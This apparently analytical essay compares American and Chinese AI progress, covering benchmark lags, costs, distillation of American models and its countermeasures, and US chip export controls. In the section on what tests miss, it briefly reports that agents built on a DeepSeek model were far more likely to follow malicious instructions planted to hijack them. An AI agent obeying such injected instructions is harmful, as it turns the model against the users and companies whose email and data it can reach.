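CAISI's assessment of DeepSeek's V4 Pro is weaker evidence about China as a whole than about DeepSeek. On Epoch AI's index, V4 Pro scored lower than Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot had released four days earlier. K2.6 scored 151.0, a level American models had first passed about five months before, in November 2025. CAISI's next assessment also suggests a shorter gap, since it found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, had placed it between two Claude models released within the previous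 two months, though it was apparently referring to programming tests.

The lag in hacking is worth estimating separately because hacking is one of the dangers that people most want time to prepare for. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated the lag on cyber tasks alone at four to seven months. By November, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* had found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at these tasks, performed as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. Neither estimate is much of a guide to the lag in mathematics or science.

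### Kimi K3 and the shrinking percentages

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and many people concluded that China had caught up. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, far more than any earlier open-weight model. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg Businessweek report, said K3 had practically matched Anthropic's most advanced model at a fraction of the cost. In Moonshot's own results, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 tests and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, but Claude Fable 5 on only 12.

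Those 35 tests were a favourable selection. As scaling01 points out, 24 of them measured vision or the ability to carry out tasks as an agent. The selection included no hacking tests and little serious mathematics. When Epoch AI tested K3 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the model scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old.

scaling01 calculated K3's lag on two indexes. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short programming problems, K3 was less than two months behind. On a preliminary ECI score, it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. Epoch AI later gave K3 a higher score, 157.3, but that is still between the same two American models, so the range does not change.

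The essay also projected when Chinese developers would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched in April 2026. scaling01 estimated the model's ECI score at 161. If past trends continued, Chinese developers would reach that score between late December 2026 and March 2027, or 8.6 to 11 months after the launch. This forward-looking gap is about twice K3's backward-looking one, but the estimate depends on an uncertain score for Mythos and on only a few Chinese releases.

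Other reports gave the gap as a percentage, which made it look small. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence measured the gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May. By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%, another record low.

The percentage-point gap between two models' scores can shrink even when the follower is as far behind as before. If the leader's odds of solving any task are always nine times the follower's, the gap still narrows as both scores approach 100%.

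| Leader solves | Follower solves | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 40 points |
| 90% | 50% | 40 points |
| 99% | 92% | 7 points |

The difference collapses in the last row only because the test has become too easy for the leader.

Percentage leads in rankings based on people's preferences can also mislead. Abiri cites a 1.7% American lead on Chatbot Arena, a figure from Stanford's AI Index. But Arena ratings work like chess ratings, in which only the difference between two players' ratings means anything. Adding 1,000 to every rating would make all the percentages smaller and change nothing else.

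Such ratings are easier to interpret as a chance of winning. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports ratings for building web pages of 1,593 for GLM-5.2 and 1,654 for Claude Fable 5. On the usual scale, that gap means voters would prefer Fable 5 about 59% of the time. The advantage is real but modest, and it reflects which pages people liked, not whether the model could do something harder.

### The figures at the end of 2026

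Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that the software organisation Mozilla estimated in September 2026 that Chinese open-weight models were four months behind. The newest general estimate, which 80,000 Hours gave in late 2026, is six and a half months, a backward-looking figure based on dozens of tests.

Tom's Hardware suggested in late November that the gap might grow to nine months, its own projection based on tighter chip rules and new defences against distillation. In support, it cited a gap of six to seven months between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, which it described as a gap in general intelligence. That figure appears to be Barry's, which covers only hacking.

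It also reports a wide gap on the Artificial Analysis index, where Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. In August, the gap between Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 was three points. New American models explain some of the change, but Artificial Analysis had also changed its tests, adding one that measures how often a model makes things up. Comparing the two gaps therefore doesn't show how much ground Chinese developers lost in the autumn.

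Together, these estimates fit an American lead of about six or seven months that shrinks to four or five when a strong Chinese model comes out and grows again when American companies respond. They do not show the gap steadily closing.

### What the tests miss

American companies finish models well before the public can use them. According to scaling01, Anthropic's employees had Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. If its score was about 161, no publicly released model matched it until GPT-5.5 Pro in late April, so the true frontier was about two months ahead of the public one. Chinese companies hold models back too. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai delayed publishing the model's weights because of its hacking abilities. Delays change the gap only if they are longer in one country than in the other, and scaling01 guesses that more thorough American safety testing adds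 about a month.

Tuning models to well-known tests also makes the gap look smaller than it is. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes the practice as standard across much of the industry and says many companies buy training data for the tests on which they are behind. American companies do this too, but Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests. Heavier tuning by Chinese companies could explain the difference between DeepSeek's two months and CAISI's eight, although CAISI's tests also included more of the long, practical tasks at which V4 Pro was weak.

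In CAISI's 2025 evaluation, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted to hijack them. General capability scores do not measure this vulnerability, but it would matter a great deal to a company deciding whether to give a model access to its email.

Tests of frontier capability can also make Chinese models look less useful than they are, because most paying customers don't need a model that can solve research mathematics. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, say that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. The claim about R1 is surely an exaggeration, but a model six months behind the frontier in 2026 can do far more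 paid work than one six months behind could in 2025.

El Financiero reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase have adopted Chinese models. It also reports that the San Francisco start-up Polsia cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a model from the Shanghai company MiniMax. Polsia's founder said he would use Anthropic if cost were not a problem.

### What it costs to develop and run them

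DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure covers only a final training run, and more recent figures show how much other research computing such a number leaves out. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses the stock market filings of MiniMax and Z.ai to estimate what share of each company's research computing went into the final training of released models, and compares the results with an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

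| Company | Period | Spending on research compute | Share for final training | Implied cost of final training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |

The rest of the money went on experiments, artificial training data and models the companies never released. OpenAI spent about 23 times as much as Z.ai and 35 times as much as MiniMax, so the Chinese companies were working with far less money. But Z.ai spent roughly eight times as much on research computing as on final training, so the cost of its final runs alone would greatly understate its spending.

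Denain and Wu expected followers to need fewer experiments, because the leaders have already shown what works. MiniMax did spend a larger share on final training than OpenAI, but Z.ai's share was about the same as OpenAI's. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on a rough estimate for its video models, without which its share falls to about 12%. Z.ai's spending excludes hardware that it owns. Three companies are also too few to show whether the expectation is right.

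Comparing models by price per word can mislead, because some models write much more than others to finish the same job. In CAISI's 2025 tests, an American model performed about as well as DeepSeek's best for 35% less money. By May 2026, DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of seven tests, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher.

The saving is much larger against the best American models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* puts the average cost per task on the Artificial Analysis index in August 2026 at $0.68 for GLM-5.3, $0.84 for Kimi K3 and $2.34 for Claude Opus 5. Claude Opus 5 scored 63 on the index, and the two Chinese models each scored 60.

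Bloomberg Businessweek and the testing company Vals AI asked seven models to build the same online coffee shop, and most produced a fully working site. The table shows the costs El Financiero reports for four of the models, alongside their ECI scores.

| Model | Country | ECI score | Cost of the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | United States | 162.5 | $48.99 |
| Kimi K3 | China | 157.3 | $11.91 |
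| GPT-5.6 Luna | United States | 156.2 | $4.35 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | China | 153.6 | $4.08 |

On a single task, Kimi K3 cost a quarter as much as Fable 5 but almost three times as much as Luna, OpenAI's budget model, which has nearly the same ECI score. CAISI did find V4 Pro more cost-efficient than American models of similar ability, but its largest saving over GPT-5.4 mini on any test was 53%, less than Kimi K3's saving over Fable 5. Some of the Chinese models' reputation for cheapness therefore probably comes from comparing them with the most expensive American models, which are also more capable.

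## How much Chinese progress depends on American models

An American slowdown would slow Chinese developers only to the extent that they depend on American models. If they depended on those models entirely, they could never overtake American developers. An *Economist* article that Hindustan Times reprinted in October 2026 compares Chinese developers to a water-skier, who can briefly go faster than the boat but can't pass it.

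The comparison goes too far, because Chinese developers have their own researchers, chips and data, and would keep working if American progress stopped. Several estimates suggest that without American models to learn from, they would be about twice as far behind as they are now. That is plausible, but it depends on an uncertain estimate of the gap in compute and on limited evidence about how much distillation helps.

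### How progress spreads from the leader

Distillation has become more valuable as developers have moved their spending from pre-training to reinforcement learning. If a model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts, its developer must pay for about 1,000 attempts to get one good answer to train it on. Once the model can solve such problems reliably, a follower can get a good answer from it for the price of one attempt. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that the follower can also choose its questions to target particular skills.

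Distillation doesn't remove the need for chips, though. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded, notes that the student model's ability depends partly on how much compute its developer has for training. A small student also gains less from a large teacher model than a bigger student would.

A follower can also save money by reproducing an idea that others have shown to work. After OpenAI released o1, other companies knew that training a model to reason was worth paying for. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that several of them produced reasoning models within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Epoch AI still doubts that such effects are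 large enough to close the gap.

Developers buy training data and reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model practises tasks and a program scores the results. The leading companies pay a premium for the newest material, but according to ChinaTalk, suppliers often sell it to other customers a few months later at a much lower price.

Researchers who change jobs take knowledge of what worked and what failed, and others hear about it through gossip. This knowledge probably spreads less from the United States to China than between companies in San Francisco, since most of the researchers in the study Qian cites stayed at American institutions. But one or two people may be enough to pass on a valuable idea.

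Stealing a model's weights could matter more than any of this, because the thief gets the whole model, including the abilities that distillation fails to copy, possibly before its developer has released it. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, believes that well-resourced states can already steal weights and that American companies cannot prevent it. If the stolen model could do AI research by itself, the thief could use it to develop the next one.

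### An estimate based on compute

ChinaTalk reports an IFP estimate that distillation shortens the American lead by about 6.5 months. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capability has risen with compute in the past, that should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. Subtracting the effect of distillation leaves about 6.5 months, which is close to the measured gap.

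Suppose that each doubling of compute is worth the same number of months:

- 16 times the compute is four doublings (2 × 2 × 2 × 2).
- 13 months / 4 = 3.25 months per doubling.
- 6.5 months / 3.25 = two doublings, or four times the compute.

On this reading, distillation helps Chinese developers about as much as having four times as many chips would.

The growth rates that CSIS cites for compute and algorithms give almost the same result. Together, they advance the frontier as though its compute were doubling every 3.2 months. Compute alone takes more than five months to double, but a developer short of chips still benefits from better algorithms. With a sixteenth of the frontier's compute, it would be 12.7 months behind.

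This second calculation assumes that Chinese developers get better algorithms as soon as American ones do, although Americans discover many of them. The 13 months may already include a lot of help from American ideas. If so, Chinese developers depend on American progress for more than the 6.5 months that IFP attributes to distillation. ChinaTalk also suspects that the true figure is somewhat higher, because of theft, cheaper training material and news of research techniques.

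IFP's own report of August 2026 gave different figures. It put the American advantage in compute at about tenfold and the lead at about eight months, and said that countering distillation could add about seven more. The seven months come from an unnamed "US industry estimate", and American AI companies want the government to act against distillation. Together, these figures imply a lead of 15 months without distillation, or 4.5 months per doubling of compute. Distillation would then be worth as much as having slightly less than three times as many chips, rather than four times as many.

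Other estimates of the compute advantage are lower still, such as the five times used in AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*. The table shows why the estimate matters, assuming 3.25 months per doubling and an actual lead of 6.5 months.

| American advantage in compute | Lead from compute alone | Months that distillation and other spillovers must explain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times (AI Futures Project) | 7.5 months | 1.0 |
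| 9 times (Parrack) | 10.3 months | 3.8 |
| 10 times (IFP, August 2026) | 10.8 months | 4.3 |
| 16 times (IFP, as ChinaTalk reports it) | 13.0 months | 6.5 |

If the advantage is only fivefold, the shortage of chips explains nearly the whole gap, and Chinese developers may gain very little from distillation.

Some of these estimates differ because they count different things. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis that found 74% of the world's high-end AI compute in the United States and 14% in China, a ratio of about five to one. But each country divides its chips among many companies and uses, so the ratio between the companies that train the best models is more relevant here. The 16-fold estimate compares those companies, though it is hard to verify because most of them don't publish how many chips they use.

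The calculation also assumes that both sides use their chips equally well. If Chinese developers got twice as much out of each chip, the effective American advantage would be eightfold, and distillation would have to explain only about three months. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers are more efficient overall. Companies with more chips can run more experiments, and American companies can adopt any improvements Chinese companies publish.

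Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, similarly told *The Economist* that he thinks the gap could almost double without distillation. The article puts the gap at three to six months.

### The evidence for distillation

DeepSeek's R1 paper has the clearest evidence of what distillation can do. It compares two ways of improving a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. After more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model scored 47.0% on the AIME mathematics contest. When DeepSeek instead trained it on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1's help, it scored 72.6%, not far below R1's own 79.8%, and the training took much less compute. *The Economist* reports that the same kind of training raised a smaller DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%.

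DeepSeek concluded that distillation was economical, but that going beyond the existing frontier might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

IFP used these experiments to calibrate its estimate, according to ChinaTalk, which calls such evidence useful but scarce. The experiments are an imperfect guide to the frontier because DeepSeek could read R1's full reasoning, whereas American companies hide most of their models' reasoning. The students were also small models learning from a much larger one. A Chinese company's best model is already closer to its American teacher, so it probably has less to gain.

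Anthropic has disclosed how much material Chinese companies have collected from its models. In a February 2026 report, which Georgetown University researcher Helen Toner (2026) described to the Senate, it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges. MiniMax was responsible for roughly 13 million of them and concentrated on programming tasks that a model carries out as an agent. In September, Anthropic reported that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. Alibaba accounted for 151 million exchanges, according to ChinaTalk, and was also interested in software engineering.

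The February total is about 20 times the number of examples DeepSeek used for its distilled models, and the September total is more than 200 times that number. The units are not quite comparable, because a single programming task can take many exchanges.

The amount a company collected was a poor guide to how good its models became. MiniMax made about four-fifths of the exchanges that Anthropic reported in February, but the best Chinese model at the time was Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert concludes from what the companies used Claude for that the campaigns probably had a very mixed effect. He considers most distillation fairly benign, since developers often use a strong model just to clean up and refine data they already have. He accepts that distillation can help a company catch up much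 faster in a particular area, and that Anthropic may have missed some of the companies' use of Claude.

Anthropic has an interest in making the problem look serious, because it sells the models in question and wants Congress to outlaw distillation on this scale. OpenAI and Google have reported similar campaigns, but they have the same interest.

In November 2026, Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, relying mostly on Chinese sources. The Straits Times published the review as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. For example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1 in 2024, translated them with another OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a Qwen model. In 2025, Alibaba's researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write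 training material in languages other than Chinese, which they refined and scored before training smaller Qwen models.

Reuters also found that Beijing encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, though the government documents do not tell companies to distil American models. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation is attractive because a Chinese team can pay once for an American model's answer to a difficult question, then reuse that answer in training.

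The review is good evidence that distilling American models is ordinary practice in China, but weaker evidence that Chinese companies built their best models this way, because the projects Reuters describes were fairly modest. One paper from February 2026 still used GPT-4o as the teacher, nearly two years after OpenAI released it.

### What Chinese developers contribute themselves

An American official told Reuters that Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed and said that engineering, algorithms, data and model design mattered too. Kyle Chan of Brookings said in testimony to the House committee on China in April 2026 that the distillation campaigns were serious, but that they could improve models only to a limited extent and did not fully explain Chinese progress.

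America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that Chinese models have stayed a few months behind so consistently that repeated copying is a better explanation than independent innovation. But a constant ratio of American to Chinese compute would also produce a constant lag. If American companies had 16 times as much compute and both sides' compute grew at the same rate, Chinese models would stay about 13 months behind without copying anything. The evidence for copying is that the actual gap is shorter than 13 months, and the strength of that evidence depends on how accurate the compute estimate is.

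Some Chinese models identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT, which suggests that their training data included outputs from American models. The developers may not have added these outputs deliberately, since they also appear on ordinary web pages, including some in V3's training data.

Chinese developers have also done important original work, especially on efficiency, such as DeepSeek's compressed key-value cache. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* says that China leads the world in this kind of research, but most of its innovations go into products that imitate American ones. DeepSeek might not have built a language model without an American example. A source told the newsletter that the company was considering nuclear fusion, air taxis and chip design until ChatGPT convinced its founder, Liang Wenfeng, that language models were a good bet.

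When Americans raised distillation at a meeting in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese officials called it a standard technique, according to Reuters. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but promised nothing specific. Later that month, after the White House accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, Beijing replied that American companies had copied Chinese models too, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *États-Unis ou Chine* (2026). Spillover does run both ways, as it did with R1, but that doesn't show how much Chinese companies gain from American models.

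The White House's account is also hard to reconcile with the idea that distillation explains most of China's progress. In April 2026 it said that distilled models did not match the full performance of the originals and only appeared comparable on certain tests. If this is right, distillation has improved Chinese companies' test scores more than their models' real abilities. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that the White House's claim was no longer consistently true, and gave the hacking abilities of Z.ai's GLM-5.1 as an example.

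ByteDance, which owns TikTok, may provide the most useful evidence from the Chinese side. In July 2026, its founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly told the company's AI researchers to stop distilling other companies' models. The Information, a technology news site, reported that he wanted to avoid angering the White House. The Chinese outlet LatePost gave another reason, paraphrasing Zhang as saying that distillation could at best keep closing the gap and would make it difficult to truly overtake.

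*The Economist* reports that Zhang admitted the decision was causing ByteDance to fall behind. A Chinese company has little reason to exaggerate its need for American models, so this is more persuasive than the same claim from Anthropic, though it is a second-hand report about one company. ByteDance can offer weaker models for a while because it earns money elsewhere, but a start-up that depends on its latest model might not be able to.

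### The defences of autumn 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum by early April 2026, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Fudan University. By the autumn, OpenAI and Anthropic had added stronger defences. Both hide their models' full reasoning and use software to detect attempts to extract it. Anthropic also charges for requests that its models refuse as suspected distillation.

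Anthropic says early evidence suggests its measures have cut the amount of data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%. OpenAI reports that its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to less than 1%. Both companies are judging their own work, and Anthropic expects people to find ways around its defences. It also expects the measures to cost it perhaps 5 to 7% of its revenue, which suggests it takes the problem seriously.

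Even a 99% cut to the 180 million messages in Anthropic's September report might leave enough data to be useful. The remaining 1.8 million would be more than twice the number of examples DeepSeek used for its distilled models. Follower companies may also get data that Anthropic cannot easily track, such as conversations bought from third parties, which Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, describes as harder to stop than direct collection.

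Hiding a model's reasoning also protects some skills better than others. It works best when the reasoning is the valuable part, as in a mathematics problem whose answer is a single number. A customer who pays for code has to receive it, and tests can show whether it works. ChinaTalk thinks Chinese developers have gained most from American progress in programming, where they are closest to the frontier. Programming is also the skill a model needs most for AI research and hacking.

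The defences had not had time to show their full effect by early December 2026. Even if Chinese progress stopped, the gap could grow by only one month each month, so it would take at least six and a half months to double. Developers had also collected data for many of the autumn's models before the defences were in place. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* cites a report from The Information that DeepSeek is now having difficulty with the tighter security. But Washington restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips at about the same time, so if Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell which measure was responsible.

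If the defences work, the American lead should grow. But Chinese companies would then have to rely more on their own research, as ByteDance already intends to, and an American slowdown would slow them less.

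## Whether chip export controls hold China back or spur it on

Chinese developers also depend on American chips, which Washington restricts to protect the American lead. Both sides of the argument over those restrictions cite DeepSeek. Opponents say a shortage of chips made DeepSeek efficient, while supporters say the company had good chips because Washington wrote its first export rule badly.

The controls have almost certainly made computing power scarcer in China, but there is much weaker evidence that scarcity made Chinese AI better than it would otherwise have been.

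### What Washington allowed, and when

The first rule, of 7 October 2022, covered a chip only if it exceeded both of two limits. One was on how fast the chip exchanges data with other chips. The other was a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. TPP is the number of operations a second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

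According to CSIS, officials assumed that Nvidia would need years to design a chip that stayed under one limit while exceeding the other. But Nvidia's chips contain electrical fuses, which the company can blow to switch off a defective part. It used them to slow the connections of its A100, which it could then sell in China as the A800. The H800, an H100 with slower connections, needed only a minor redesign. Former officials told CSIS that the government understood the problem by December 2022 but didn't act until October 2023. Nvidia sold more than $9 billion of products to China in the year between the two rules, though not all of them were AI chips.

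The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap on 17 November 2023. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), it replaced the limit on connection speed with one on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area. Without a density limit, a Chinese company could have bought many small chips, each below the TPP limit, and joined them together. Nvidia responded with the H20, whose low performance density kept it just under the new limits.

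| Chip | TPP | Memory | Memory speed | Connection speed | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 900 GB/s | Never legal |
| H800 | 15,800 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 400 GB/s | Legal until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,370 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 900 GB/s | Legal at first, under licence since 2025 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 900 GB/s | Possible under licence since January 2026 |

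Training depends mostly on processing power, and RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) puts the H20 at 6.7 times worse than the H100 on that measure. But when a model answers a user, the chip must read the active weights and the key-value cache from memory for every new token, so memory speed often determines how fast it responds. The H20's memory is about a fifth faster than the H100's. The H20 is therefore poor for training but good for running models, and for the part of reinforcement learning in which a model writes long answers. The H200 is an H100 with larger and faster memory, and it is better than the H20 at both training and running models.

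In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to the processor in an AI chip. Huawei needs it for its own chips. News of the plan had leaked that summer, and industry sources told CSIS that Huawei had stockpiled at least a year's supply, mostly from Samsung.

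The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule followed in January 2025. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with easier terms for 18 favoured countries and caps for many others. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, companies had until 15 May to comply, but the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The administration formally withdrew the rule only in November 2026.

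The Trump administration began requiring licences for Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025. That August it agreed to grant them in return for 15% of Nvidia's H20 sales in China, according to Liberal.gr's *Χουάνγκ (CEO Nvidia) για την απαγόρευση από την Κίνα*. The same article cites a *Financial Times* report that China's internet regulator had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others not to buy another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market.

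In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China for a 25% fee (Voice of America, *Законодавці США посилюють контроль за діяльністю Nvidia*, 2026). The rule that followed, published in the Federal Register on 15 January 2026, replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB a second. Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of what American customers have received. The seller must also certify that the sales will not delay American orders, and an independent American laboratory must test samples of the chips. The easing covers only chips for use inside China, so a Chinese company that wants the same chips for a data centre in Malaysia still faces a presumption of refusal.

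The November 2026 rule on rented computing power also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that report their shipments, according to National Law Review. The rule also covers training models for Chinese companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Data centres that already rented computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence, so the rule will not fully apply to them until mid-February 2027. The Bureau maintains that its 2023 rule already prohibited these rentals, which will probably surprise many companies in China and Southeast Asia, according to National Law Review.

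### The case that scarcity helped China

In the week of the DeepSeek panic, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding China up. Engineers with plenty of computing power have little reason to use it carefully, whereas DeepSeek's engineers knew they could not solve a problem by adding more chips. Brookings expects China to make its own leading chips eventually, which would give it both plentiful computing power and efficient methods. Angela Zhang, a law professor quoted by CSIS, likewise said that the United States had "inadvertently spurred" Chinese innovation.

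Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, made the commercial case against the controls. Space Daily's *Nvidia shares fall as CEO dashes hopes for China chip sales* (2025) reported that he lobbied the US and Chinese governments to allow sales, arguing that they would benefit both countries. According to Voice of America, he said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 95% to zero in 2025. Chinese customers who cannot buy from Nvidia have a reason to buy from Huawei, and their money and experience help Huawei improve.

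Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, looked for such effects by counting how often developers "fork" software for language models, which means copying it to modify it. Around major American policy events, forks rose by 0.143 a week for each China-associated project and by 0.012 for each US-associated one. The difference was largest around the chip controls. After the 2022 rule, Chinese researchers also shifted towards compression and other ways of saving computation.

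Jin and colleagues describe an association and do not claim to prove a cause. A rise of 0.143 a week is one extra copy every seven weeks, and copying software is much easier than building a frontier model. The American comparison removes the effect of events that interested everyone equally, but some events may have mattered more in China. For example, OpenAI launched ChatGPT less than two months after the first rule and did not offer it in China. The shift in research is more convincing, but it doesn't settle much, because anyone would expect researchers to economise on whatever is scarce.

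### The case that the controls came too late to stop DeepSeek

Defenders reply that the DeepSeek episode is weak evidence about well-designed controls. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which it could buy only because of the flaw in the 2022 rule, and its parent company had bought 10,000 A100s before the controls existed. FAI argued in January 2025 that new chips take two to three years to develop and reach users, so the controls would have more effect as Chinese stockpiles aged.

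Defenders of the controls also quote DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who said in July 2024 that the company had never lacked money and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Liang is a credible source because he had no reason to flatter Washington, although almost any AI executive would like more chips.

CSIS answers the complaint about lost sales by noting that Nvidia could not make enough chips to meet demand. Chips that China didn't get went to other buyers, usually American companies. The H20 was an exception because Nvidia sold it mainly to China. Jin and colleagues note that Nvidia took a multibillion-dollar charge on unsold stock when Washington began requiring licences for it. Beijing's own restrictions also weaken Huang's argument, because ending the American controls might not have brought back all the lost customers.

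RAND says that if the controls had worked from the start, DeepSeek would have had to train V3 on H20s. Training would then have taken about 18.7 million H20 hours instead of 2.79 million H800 hours. SemiAnalysis estimates that DeepSeek's fleet includes 30,000 H20s, which could have finished the run in about 26 days if DeepSeek had used all of them as efficiently as its H800s. Better controls would therefore have made V3 harder to build, but perhaps not impossible. They might have hindered DeepSeek's experiments more, because each would have needed nearly seven times as many chip-hours.

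### Whether scarcity made DeepSeek efficient

If the controls caused DeepSeek's efficiency, its engineers should have concentrated on the H800's only important weakness, the slow connections between chips. Some of their work did address this. They arranged for chips to exchange data while calculating, and they wrote some instructions in a low-level language that gave them finer control than Nvidia's usual software. But 8-bit arithmetic and the compressed key-value cache save processing and memory, and the H800 matched the H100 in both. Scarcity could still explain these savings, because a company with too few chips would want to save on everything.

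A comparison among Chinese companies is stronger evidence against the argument that scarcity drives invention. According to CSIS, only four other companies in China had as many advanced chips as DeepSeek's parent in 2022, and all four were major technology firms. If scarcity were the main cause of invention, the breakthroughs should have come from companies with fewer chips. DeepSeek's parent, a trading firm, also cared about computing efficiency long before the controls, because trading firms compete on speed.

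Developers with plenty of chips were becoming more efficient too. FAI accepts that the controls forced DeepSeek to look for tricks, but doubts that Meta or OpenAI would do better with 90% less computing power.

Even if the controls did make Chinese developers more efficient, the improvement had to be large enough to make up for the missing chips. Suppose the controls leave a developer with a fraction *k* of the computing power it would otherwise have, and multiply its efficiency by *e*. It comes out ahead only if:

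*e* × *k* > 1

Nvidia's revenue gives a rough idea of *k*. In 2023 the company said that China and a few other restricted countries had accounted for 20 to 25% of its data-centre revenue. Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026) reports that customers headquartered in China accounted for about 8% of its total revenue in the three months to 26 July 2026. If China had kept its old share, its companies would have bought 2.5 to 3 times as much. To offset the loss, the controls would have needed to make them at least 2.5 times more efficient.

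The revenue figures are an imperfect measure of computing power, since they leave out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent. DeepSeek's V3 beat the cost trend by a factor of 2.7 at most, and the controls are unlikely to explain all of that. American companies could also use the methods that DeepSeek published, and an improvement that both sides can use does little to help the side that is behind catch up.

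### Shortages and delays

After R1 made it famous, DeepSeek had widespread outages and stopped accepting new users for a time. The company blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS thinks DeepSeek had too little computing power. Yet OpenAI, which was not subject to export controls, also ran short of chips at around the same time and had to limit use of GPT-4.5. A shortage on its own shows only that demand has outgrown supply. If the controls are responsible, shortages should last longer in China than in the United States.

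Zhipu postponed releases in late 2026 because it lacked chips, one sign that the shortage is holding Chinese developers back. American companies also delayed models that year, but mainly for safety reasons.

DeepSeek's experience with Huawei's Ascend chips is more informative, because it suggests that the controls had not yet produced a good substitute for Nvidia's chips. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had tried to train R1's successor on Ascend chips but ran into persistent technical problems. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Ascend chips for running the model. CSIS describes earlier tests in which the Ascend 910C did about 60% as well as an H100 at running models but was unattractive for training. DeepSeek also expected Huawei's software to need years of work.

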